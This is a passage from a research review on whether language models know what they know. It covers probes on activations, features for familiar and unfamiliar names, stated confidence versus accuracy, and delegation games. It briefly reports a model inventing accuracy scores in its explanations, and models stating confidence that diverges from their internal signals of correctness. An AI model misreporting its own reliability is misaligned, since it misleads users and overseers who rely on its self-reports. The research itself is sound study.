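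They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters and gave them no special training. Like Hu and Levy, they compared a model's probabilities for pairs of sentences with its replies about which sentence was better. They measured whether a model's replies followed its own probabilities more closely than another model's, controlling for how similar the two models' probabilities were. Some of the models differed only in the random numbers that training started from.

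The models were usually right under both methods, but the two methods agreed only weakly on which sentences were better. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two methods each picked the grammatical sentence 85% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on about 75% of the pairs. A kappa of 0.25 would raise this to only about 81%. So a model can answer questions about grammar well without reporting the probabilities it uses to write.

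A model's replies also did not follow its own probabilities any more closely than its similarity to the other models would predict. The researchers found the same when models had to choose the next word in ordinary text, in grammatical nonsense and in random strings of words. The last two are useful because they have no right answer that would make the models agree.

This is a strict test, perhaps too strict in some comparisons. If two models are nearly identical, neither has much private information to report, and its effect would be hard to detect when even a model's own replies and probabilities correlated at 0.25 at most. But the researchers found no self-advantage among less similar models either. Their results are compatible with those of Binder and colleagues if models can learn to report on themselves but don't do so by default.

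### Predicting which answers are correct

Neither of these studies tests whether models know which of their answers are right. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained two models of similar size, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU. When they saw only the question, the two predicted either model's success about equally well. In one comparison, Llama's predictions were 77.6% accurate and Qwen's were 78.2% accurate. When they also saw the model's answer, Qwen was better at predicting both models' success. Qwen knew more of the answers itself, which presumably helped it spot mistakes.

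The tie is weaker evidence than it seems because Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would have done about as well as either model.

Xiao and colleagues also trained a single predictor, a copy of Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models. Given a question and a model's answer, it estimated the probability that the answer was right. Its AUROC was on average 0.041 higher than that of predictors trained on one model's record each. It also worked for models not included in its training. For Phi-3-mini, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record, and for Qwen3-32B the two scores were almost identical.

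The general predictor had learned from eight times as many examples as each of the others, which may account for some of its lead. The single-record predictors were also copies of Qwen3-8B by default, whichever model they judged, so most of them had no privileged access to that model. The comparison shows that models tend to fail on similar questions and in similar ways, and that an outsider can exploit this, but not that a model lacks private information about its own errors.

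Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, studied what models say without such training. They asked 20 commercial and open models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and compared the replies with the models' results. When two models disagreed about whether they could answer a factual question, the one that said "Yes" was nearly always the one that said "Yes" more often overall. We would expect this pattern if the models shared one sense of which questions are hard and differed mainly in how easy a question had to seem before they said "Yes".

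The researchers then looked at cases where one model said it could answer and another said it couldn't. The confident model did only slightly better, and this advantage disappeared once they allowed for some models being more accurate overall. Mathematics seemed to be an exception only because the reasoning models had tried to solve the problems when asked about their confidence, which the other models had not.

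A bare "Yes" or "No" might not reveal a weak private signal, but stated confidence ratings may be no better. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) found that surface signs of difficulty were more closely related to models' confidence ratings than to their decisions to hand a question over.

### Why the questions where models disagree matter

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for private information directly in language models' activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. They gave the same questions to Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B and recorded the activations at the end of each question, before the model answered. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict from these numbers whether a particular model will answer correctly.

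For example, a probe could use Llama's own activations or those of Gemma reading the same question. In both cases, it was trained to predict whether Llama got the question right. If only Llama's activations contain information about what Llama knows, the probe that uses them should do better.

On the full sets of questions, a model's own activations generally had no advantage over another model's. This was true in mathematics, and roughly true on factual questions for two of the three models. The exception was Gemma, whose activations were also the best for predicting the other models, so its advantage may just mean that it represents questions well.

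But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. This overlap can hide private information. Suppose that Gemma's activations showed perfectly whether Gemma would be right, and contained nothing specifically about Llama. A probe that used them to predict Llama's success would still be correct on about 80% of the factual questions, so the activations would seem to contain a lot of information about Llama when they contained only Gemma's private information.

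On the remaining 20%, the same probe would be wrong every time. Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the probes again on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They did not retrain the probes on these questions. Llama is right on them exactly when Gemma is wrong, so a retrained probe could have learned to predict Llama's correctness by reversing Gemma's signal about its own correctness.

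The model's own activations now gave better predictions for all three models on all three factual collections, and every difference was statistically significant. A further comparison added the larger Qwen3-32B, both as a model to predict and as another source of activations. The table gives the AUROC of the probe on the model's own activations minus that of the best probe on another model's activations.

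| Model predicted | Mintaka (facts) | TriviaQA (facts) | HotpotQA (facts) | MATH (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.000 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

All the differences on TriviaQA and HotpotQA are statistically significant, but on Mintaka only Llama's is. The paper summarises the factual advantage as about 5%, meaning that the model's own activations closed about 5% of the gap between the rival's AUROC and a perfect score of 1, not that AUROC rose by 0.05.

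The absolute scores are also low. Calculated from the published differences and percentages, the AUROC of probes on a model's own activations was about 0.49 to 0.57 on these questions, compared with about 0.71 to 0.80 on the full sets of factual questions. Most of the information that makes a model's errors predictable is therefore also present in other models. Some of the drop is expected, because questions that similar models answer differently tend to be ones that each model is unsure of.

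Choosing only disagreements also puts the outsider at a disadvantage, because any signal in Gemma's activations about Gemma's own success now suggests the opposite of Llama's result. The small gap may therefore partly reflect how much Gemma's private information lowers the probe's accuracy, rather than how much Llama's private information raises it. But this could happen only if Gemma's activations contained information specific to Gemma, so the gap is still evidence that such information exists.

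The negative result for mathematics is more convincing because outside probes did as well as the model's own, or better, even on problems chosen to put them at a disadvantage. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends mostly on its structure, which any model can detect, while success on a factual question depends on what a particular model has memorized. Consistent with this, the advantage of the model's own probes on factual questions was absent in the network's early layers and grew in later ones.

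A probe is a separate classifier, so its success doesn't mean that the model uses the same information when it answers "Yes, I know". For example, in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations while it processed one of nine sentences, then asked the model which sentence it was. Early in the model's training, a probe could already find the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. After the model had finished its basic training, its own answers were right 89.6% of the time.

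### What would count as introspection

Singh and colleagues set out two conditions for calling a report introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, and the second is *second-order computation*, meaning that the report must come from a representation of the model's own state, such as "my answer was a guess", rather than directly from the state itself.

They argue that privileged access alone is not enough for introspection, because everything a model does uses its internal states. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses internal representations of the review, but nobody would call that introspection. They also describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations become unusually large. Its reports could be very accurate, although nothing in it represents the activations as its own.

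Singh and colleagues applied the conditions to two kinds of experiment that earlier researchers had taken as evidence of introspection. In one, models learned from examples to predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text predicted the labels as well as the models did. When Singh and colleagues made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to what always choosing the more common label would give. These experiments therefore did not establish even privileged access.

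In the other kind of experiment, researchers add a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects the change. The change isn't visible in the text, so success requires privileged access. But the model might detect only that something is odd. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these trials as tampering with their activations. Both models still couldn't distinguish altered prompts from altered activations when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate option.

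They interpret Binder and colleagues' results similarly. A model that simulates its own answer has privileged access, but it may just be running its ordinary computation and reporting the result.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) argues the opposite. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, tests whether a model can predict a particular word of its own answer, predict which side it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it, recognise which of several prompts led to one of its outputs, and guess a word from clues that it wrote itself. The models had to make their predictions without reasoning in writing. The researchers chose open-ended tasks on which models gave different answers, so that general knowledge would help little. Overall, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), and the researchers conclude that models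 have privileged access to their own behaviour.

This is a partial answer at best. Unlike Binder and colleagues, they did not train the rival models on the behaviour those models had to predict, so the rivals had less information to base their predictions on. The results also don't show second-order computation, since self-simulation could produce them. None of the tasks requires a model to judge whether its answer is correct.

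Other comparisons of how well models predict or explain behaviour give mixed results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour were more useful for predicting it than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. But when *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on records of themselves and of each other, each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that models had no consistent advantage in explaining themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 predicted other models from records of their past behaviour better than those models predicted themselves from the same records.

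Privileged access matters more than second-order computation to someone deciding whether to trust an answer. A model that says "Yes" whenever its best answer has a probability above 60% might not meet the stricter condition of second-order computation, but its replies would still carry information about that model. Experiments suggest that models have a little of this information about facts, but have not shown that their ordinary self-reports use it. Invented facts would allow a cleaner test because the names in them are equally unfamiliar to every model. Park and colleagues used some as a control when they trained models.

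### What a report based on public cues is worth

A report can be useful even if an outsider could have made it. A user can start by checking the answers that came with a "No", whether the model recognised a gap in its memory or just a hard question. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) makes this argument for testing confidence as a signal without first settling whether it comes from introspection. The user also doesn't need to collect a record of the model's past answers to get the report.

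When such a record exists, an outside predictor may be better than the model at predicting whether its answers are correct. Xiao and colleagues' general predictor had an AUROC of 0.849 for Llama3-70B's answers on MMLU, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own P(True), although the predictor was a much smaller model. At an error rate of 5%, it allowed 30% more coverage (the share of questions the system answers rather than withholds) than Llama's own confidence. Some of this advantage comes from the predictor's training, since Llama's P(True) had none.

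Confidence reports that rely on public cues are a poor basis for choosing between models. Suppose a company sends each question to whichever of two models reports more confidence. If both models judge difficulty from the same cues, the company will mostly be choosing the model that says "Yes" more readily. Moran and Whiting found little in the models' replies that would help the company choose better.

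Cues can also stop working when the questions or the model change. The classifiers that Seo and colleagues trained on Llama's activity lost much of their accuracy on unfamiliar subjects. If further training teaches a model obscure facts, questions about them will look as hard as before, and a model that judges questions only by how hard they look will still report that it does not know the answers. It will also claim to know a famous fact that it lacks, a mistake that users are least likely to check for.

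## What inside the model carries the signal

Probes are slightly better at predicting whether a model will get a factual question right when they use that model's own activations rather than another model's. This doesn't tell us whether the activations record that a name is familiar, that the model has retrieved something, or that an answer is true. These usually occur together, but not when the model is confidently wrong.

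A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for every token. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, each list has 2,560 numbers. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with that many dimensions and look for a *direction* that separates the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong.

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest methods. They recorded a model's activations at the last token of each question, before it had written anything, then let it answer and marked the result. They averaged the activations for the questions it got right ($\mu_{\text{true}}$) and for those it got wrong ($\mu_{\text{false}}$). The direction $w$ is the difference between the two averages, and a new question with activations $h$ gets the score

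$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the averages. If each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones, only the first number would matter. A question at (2.5, 4) would score 0.5, slightly on the "right" side.

This question-only probe can use anything the model has computed about the question, including its apparent difficulty, but it can't evaluate an answer because the model hasn't produced one yet.

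Researchers can also look for the signal with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite each list of numbers as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They call these directions *features* and label each one by the text that activates it. The autoencoder's training uses no information about which answers were right, so a feature that tracks knowledge is less likely to do so only because of the particular questions used.

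Both methods find correlations. To test whether a direction affects what the model does, researchers *steer* the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations as it runs, then see how the output changes.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest. Then they searched for features that were active on one group and inactive on the other. They ranked each feature by its worst result across the four kinds of name, to avoid choosing features that worked for only one kind, such as basketball players.

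The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers. One was active on "LeBron James", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and on "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

The researchers then asked the chat version of the smaller, 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown names. The model declined some of them without intervention, and nearly all of them when the researchers amplified the unknown-name feature. With that feature amplified, it also declined a question about a famous player. Amplifying the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it did make the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown.

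These interventions were crude because the researchers added vectors about twice as large as the activations themselves. The results show that the features can control refusal, but not that their normal variation usually does. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers added no vectors and instead changed the model's parameters so that no part of it could write to the unknown-name direction. Refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

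The unknown-name feature also seems to interfere with recall. When the model answers a question about a player, its later layers copy information from the last token of the name to the position where the answer will go. These layers draw less on unknown names than on known ones, and amplifying the unknown-name feature made them draw less on a known name too.

Ferrando and colleagues took their features from a dictionary built on the base model. The chat version was later trained to decline questions, and that training apparently connected refusal to a familiarity signal the base model already had.

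### Refusal as the default

A few months later, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They built a more readable stand-in for the model from 30 million features and diagrammed which features affected which others on a given prompt. They then tested the diagram by changing those features in the real model.

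In one prompt, the researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. When they presented the question as plain text to continue, the model wrote "Pickleball". When it came from a user in a chat, the model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of such a person.

The apology came from a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in almost any chat switch these on, so the model refuses by default. For a question about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. Nothing suppresses that group for the Batkin question. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed these features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified".

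This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly. Strongly suppressing them made the model decline to answer. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, the model answered that it could not confidently name a paper.

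Once the model had started to answer the Karpathy question, a well-known paper in his field was a sensible guess. Its mistake was to answer at all, which it seems to have done because it recognised his name. A model that relied on the same signal when asked "Do you know the answer?" would answer "Yes" because the name was familiar, not because it knew the answer. It could also answer "No" to a question about an unfamiliar name even if it would have produced the right answer.

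Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples because the method worked on them, and they say it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also had to change the features by large amounts. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the Jordan question, whereas the corresponding change in Gemma made it refuse a question about a famous player. Familiarity is probably one of several things that determine whether a model answers.

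### Predicting mistakes from the question

Models know less about obscure subjects, so their familiarity with a subject should still predict many of their mistakes. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probe only on trivia questions and tested it on other kinds. They compared it with the confidence that each model stated when asked how likely it was to answer correctly, and with a classifier that was given only a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the AUROC of each method for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the six models they tested.

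| Questions | Probe | Text-only classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Countries of cities | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

On factual questions, the model's activations contained much more information about whether it would make a mistake than its stated confidence did. The comparison favours the probe trained on those activations, because it learned from thousands of marked answers while the model got no training in stating its confidence. However, the probe also worked well after training on as few as 160 questions.

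For the other five models, the text-only classifier scored higher than the probe on trivia, so a probe's good score on trivia does not prove that it has found information available only inside the model. The text-only classifier did much worse on unfamiliar subjects. Across the three other factual sets and six models, the probe scored higher than the classifier in 17 of 18 comparisons.

The probe failed on word problems for every model, with AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.60. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) also did worse on word problems than on trivia when they trained it only on trivia. A word problem may contain nothing unfamiliar to the model, and the model can make its mistake after the probe has read its activations.

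The most extreme scores suggest that the probe's direction tracks how much relevant information the model has, which is often but not always enough to get the answer right. Some models wrote "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed them for an answer, and these questions tended to score even lower than the ones they attempted and got wrong. One of the wrong answers with high scores was about A. A. Milne, the famous author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*. Mistral 7B gave his birth year as 1892, which is close to the correct year, 1882.

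Ferrando and colleagues found a single feature in an earlier Gemma chat model that predicted, before the model answered, whether it would make a mistake (AUROC 0.73). The feature was also active on news reports in which the cause of a fire was still under investigation or a man's condition had not been disclosed. The model may therefore represent gaps in its own knowledge in much the same way as gaps in other people's.

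Transfer was poorer in a study of Gemma 3 4B. Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, trained probes on nine collections of medical questions and five of reading comprehension, where the answer is in a passage the model has just read. For medical questions, the average AUROC was 0.62 on the collection a probe was trained on and 0.56 on the other medical collections. For reading comprehension, it fell from 0.76 to 0.71. Probes trained on one kind of task did no better than chance on the other.

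The medical figures are noisy because two of the nine test sets contained only eight mistakes each and a small language model marked the answers. The probes had also learned chance patterns in their training questions. A probe trained on eight of the medical sets using all 2,560 numbers scored 0.63 on the ninth, but probes using 250 of those numbers, picked at random, averaged 0.68. Some of the failures to transfer may therefore be due more to how researchers train probes than to what the model contains.

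### When the model gives a wrong answer but ranks the right one higher

A probe works better at the last token of the model's answer than at the end of the question. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let models answer freely and compared probe readings at different tokens. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the answer itself is "Hartford". For Mistral 7B on trivia, the AUROC was 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.85 at the last token of the answer itself, and 0.71 at the end of the whole reply. For mathematics, it rose from 0.72 at the end of the question to 0.92 at the answer.

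Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and picked the one the probe scored highest. If a model gives the same wrong answer 20 times and the right one 3 times, a majority vote picks the wrong answer. The probe can still pick the right one if the model's activations look different when it writes that answer.

The probe made little difference on questions that the model usually got right. The large gains, 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases, came on questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer. In one group of these questions, the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time and the right one at least once. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model can encode the right answer and yet keep giving a wrong one.

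The probe picked out the right answer after the model had produced it, which doesn't show that the right answer was in the activations while the model was writing the wrong one. The probe had also learned which patterns go with being right from answers marked right or wrong, and the model has no such marks when it replies. Still, this is knowledge in the sense that *Inside-Out* later made precise, since something in the model ranks the right answer above the wrong one.

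These probes also transferred badly. They worked across tasks that needed similar skills, such as recalling facts, but on other tasks they rarely did better than the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which are available from the model's output without a probe.

The researchers also trained probes to predict how a model's 30 answers would be distributed. Across four models, the probes' AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model kept repeating one wrong answer. The mistakes that repeated sampling misses are therefore also hard to detect from the activations.

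### Mistakes that look like correct recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Texts about Barack Obama often mention Chicago. A model that has learned this association can use it both to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly and to say, wrongly, that he was born in Chicago. The same process produces both answers. The process is different when the model guesses that someone it has no information about was born in Portland, because the person's name contributes very little to the answer.

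To sort real mistakes this way, the researchers gave Llama 3 8B 12,293 factual sentences to complete. They then blocked the flow of information from the name to the place where the model predicts the answer, and measured how much its probabilities changed. A mistake counted as *associated* with the name if the probabilities changed more than they did for the average correct answer. Of the 8,787 mistakes, 1,406 were associated and 7,381 were not.

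The table shows how well different signals separated each kind of mistake from correct answers.

| Signal | AUROC, associated mistakes | AUROC, other mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Activations at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views for the name | 0.48 | 0.87 |

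Page views, shown in the last row, don't measure anything inside the model, yet they detected the other mistakes nearly as well as the probes did. Mistakes are detectable in large part because they concern obscure people. Neither page views nor the probability of the answer helped detect associated mistakes, and the best probe was mediocre at it.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. Part of this result follows from their method, because they defined associated mistakes as those that depend on the name at least as much as correct answers typically do. They acknowledge this and show that the similarity between these mistakes and correct answers extends to parts of the process they didn't use for sorting, such as the strength of the activations at the name itself.

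Associated mistakes made up only 16% of all mistakes, but this share depends heavily on how popular the name is. The published breakdown implies about 1% for the least popular names and 29% for the most popular. People presumably ask more about popular subjects, so ordinary users would see these mistakes more often than the overall figure suggests.

The researchers also trained the model to decline questions. After training on 1,000 of the other mistakes, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that had led to associated mistakes. That was no higher than the 29.5% it declined among questions it had originally answered correctly. Training directly on associated mistakes raised their refusal rate only to 33%.

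Some mistakes may therefore be undetectable from inside the model. Whether a probe can detect a particular mistake probably depends on what else the model has learned. If it has learned both that Obama was born in Honolulu and that he is connected to Chicago, the right answer is available to compare with the wrong one, and a probe like Orgad and colleagues' might detect the mistake. If the training texts mostly repeated a falsehood and the model has learned nothing that conflicts with it, a probe has nothing to find. A check against an outside source could still catch the mistake, and Cheang and colleagues recommend combining models with such checks.

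### Whether self-reports use the signal

Rubin and colleagues' experiment on altered sentences showed that a model may be unable to report something that a probe can detect. The model could also be unable to report these signals when it replies to a meta question.

To test the link directly, Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a particular player, film, city or song, and told it to answer yes or no. Gemma leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names. Amplifying the unknown-name feature on a known name made "Yes" less likely, and amplifying the known-name feature on an unknown name made it slightly more likely. The familiarity signal therefore affects Gemma's answer, but much less than the unknown-name feature affected refusals.

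Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked three open models a set of questions and separately asked them how confident they were, as a percentage, of answering each one correctly. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the activations from the direct question predicted how often the model would be right over 50 attempts, with a correlation of 0.80. Another probe, on the activations from the confidence question, predicted the confidence the model would state. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction.

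Steering Llama 3.1 8B along a stated-confidence direction raised its average confidence on trivia from 48% to 88%, and steering it the opposite way lowered the average to 18%. Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have accurate information about their own chances of being correct but do not report it accurately. They also built a system that reads the accuracy signal and steers the stated confidence to match, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

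The system shows that something outside the model can use the information. The perpendicular directions are weaker evidence that the model itself ignores it. If two numbers in the activations always rise and fall together, a probe that reads only the first will always agree with a probe that reads only the second, even though their directions are perpendicular. When Miao and Ungar compared averages instead of probe weights, the directions for confidence and accuracy overlapped somewhat, with a similarity of up to 0.26. A stronger test would be to steer the model along the accuracy direction and see whether its stated confidence changes accordingly.

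In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced in more detail how a model produces the confidence it states after an answer. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and the model's own answer, then asked how confident it was. The model might compute its confidence only when asked, or it might already have a judgment stored from when it processed the answer.

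The evidence suggests that the model stores a judgment of its confidence after answering, rather than working it out when it reports it. At the line break just after the answer, the researchers replaced the model's activations with those from a question on which it had been unsure. Its reported confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Swapping in activations from another question on which it was confident had no such effect. Cutting off access to the question and answer from the position where the model states its confidence made little difference, so the model wasn't working out its confidence afresh there. The activations after the answer explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while the answer's token probabilities explained only 10%, so the stored judgment contained more than those probabilities.

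Kumaran and colleagues could also decode confidence and correctness at places where intervening changed nothing. At the last token before the answer, a probe could weakly predict the confidence the model would later state, but steering there did not change that confidence. A successful probe is therefore not evidence that the model uses the information at that position.

In the paired test, the meta question comes without an answer, so the model has no stored judgment of one and must rely on something else, perhaps the familiarity that Ferrando and colleagues found. Even a stored judgment does not guarantee accuracy, since Gemma's confidence after answering had an AUROC of only 0.71.

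Two other studies suggest that a model's confidence, accurate or not, determines whether it answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), activations just before the answer to a multiple-choice question explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. After the researchers controlled for the model's confidence, the remaining correctness signal predicted its refusals no better than chance. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that the direction in Gemma 4 31B that best predicted whether the model would commit to an answer was nearly perpendicular to the one that best predicted whether the answer was right. Steering along the part of the stated-confidence direction that was independent of token probabilities changed how often the model abstained.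 If these results hold more widely, a false association that raises a model's confidence will make it more likely both to say that it knows the answer and to give the wrong one.

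## Choosing to answer, hand over or decline

A model can act on its uncertainty without being asked how confident it is. Psychologists who study animals have to rely on such actions, because an animal can't report what it knows. In one common design, they give the animal a perceptual or memory task of varying difficulty and let it opt out of any trial. If it tends to skip the trials it would have failed, something in the animal seems to track its chances of success. But hard trials may look different from easy ones, and an animal could learn to skip them based on appearance alone.

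Christopher Ackerman turned this design into a game for language models in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025). He based a second game on experiments that test whether animals can anticipate their own behaviour by letting them choose a tool or hide food for later.

### Answer or delegate

In the Delegate Game, a model and an imaginary teammate together try to answer as many questions correctly as they can. The prompt starts with 50 earlier questions and the model's answers to them. It shows which questions the teammate got right, but not which ones the model did. For each new question, the model either answers or hands it to the teammate. It should hand over a question whenever the teammate is more likely to get it right. Ackerman had already given the model all the questions in an ordinary test, so he knew which ones it could answer.

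He used hard science questions and obscure factual questions, each in multiple-choice and short-answer versions. To separate self-knowledge from judgments about how hard a question looks, he controlled for the question's subject, length, share of non-alphabetic characters and, where available, human difficulty ratings or answer type. For models with available token probabilities, he also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would answer correctly. He then calculated a partial correlation, which measures how closely the model's decisions followed its earlier results after accounting for these cues.

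Many of the 17 models did better than chance, but the correlation with earlier correctness never exceeded 0.3. At a plain correlation of 0.3, a model that could get half of all the questions right and chose to answer half would answer 65% of the questions it could get right and 35% of the others. That gives a type 2 d-prime of about 0.77, between the scores of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.2 in the paired test, which did not control for how hard a question looked.

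The decisions followed the model's earlier uncertainty more closely. Ackerman measured uncertainty by how widely the model had spread its probability over the four options in the first test, and the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. A model can act consistently on a confidence signal that poorly predicts whether its answers are right, and here the token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75. Newer models did better on both measures, although the trend in the correlation with correctness fell just short of significance on one of the four question sets.

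The models also relied on misleading cues. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they had done better than average on these in the first test. Claude Opus 4.1's explanations for its choices sometimes included made-up scores. These put its accuracy on the earlier questions at 22% when it delegated and 64% when it decided to answer.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet led its team to a higher score than either player could have reached alone, with gains of 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones. A correlation of 0.3 allows gains of about this size. If the model in the example above had a teammate who was right half the time on every kind of question, the team would get 57.5% right instead of 50%.

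Many of the other models handed over far too many questions or too few. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an earlier report on the same experiments, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash handed over too many and GPT-4.1 too few. The pattern was much the same when the models could pass instead of handing over to a teammate, so misjudging the teammate does not fully explain it. These models may have had a usable signal of what they knew but applied the wrong threshold to it, like the models that say "No" too readily in the paired test.

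Ackerman had some models choose between answering and delegating before they could give any answer. This tested whether a model delegates because every answer is less probable than the word for "delegate", which would require no judgment about its own knowledge. The correlations shrank but mostly remained.

### Giving a different answer

In the Second Chance Game, the model receives a question from the first test again. The prompt states, truthfully or not, that the model's previous answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one, but does not show that answer. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have answered and choose something else.

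Any change of wording makes models change some answers, so Ackerman ran the game again with a neutral message as a baseline. This message said the response had been lost in transmission and asked the model to choose again. His score is the increase in changed answers over this baseline, divided by the largest increase possible. If a model changed 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 60% after a message saying they were wrong, it would score 40/80, or 0.5.

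The best models reached about this level. A model with no information about its earlier answer could do better by choosing at random among the four options, which would change its answer 75% of the time, but the models did not seem to do this. According to the earlier report, when GPT-4o changed its answer to a factual question, 73% of the time it chose the option it had ranked second in the first test. Choosing at random among the other three options would have picked that option 33% of the time. Some models also became more uncertain during the game, so they might have been adding randomness to their choices. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed their answers on both sets of questions in a way that none of the rival explanations accounted for.

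Models changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain at first. This is odd if they were predicting their own answers, because a confident answer should be the easiest to predict and avoid. Perhaps the message just lowers the probability of the most likely option. A small reduction would switch the model to its second choice when the top two options were close, but not when it was confident, and the model would not need to predict its answer.

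Like Binder and colleagues' experiments on self-prediction, this game does not test whether a model knows that its answer is right.

### When declining pays

Whether a model should answer depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $c$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right expects to earn $p - (1-p)c$ by answering. This is more than 0 when

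$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses one and declining scores zero, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% confident. A penalty of 3 points raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. With no penalty, the threshold is 0, so any guess is worth making.

The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. Suppose the penalty is 3, and a model is 80% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time. It will follow the rule, answer, and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

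### Predicting success on tasks

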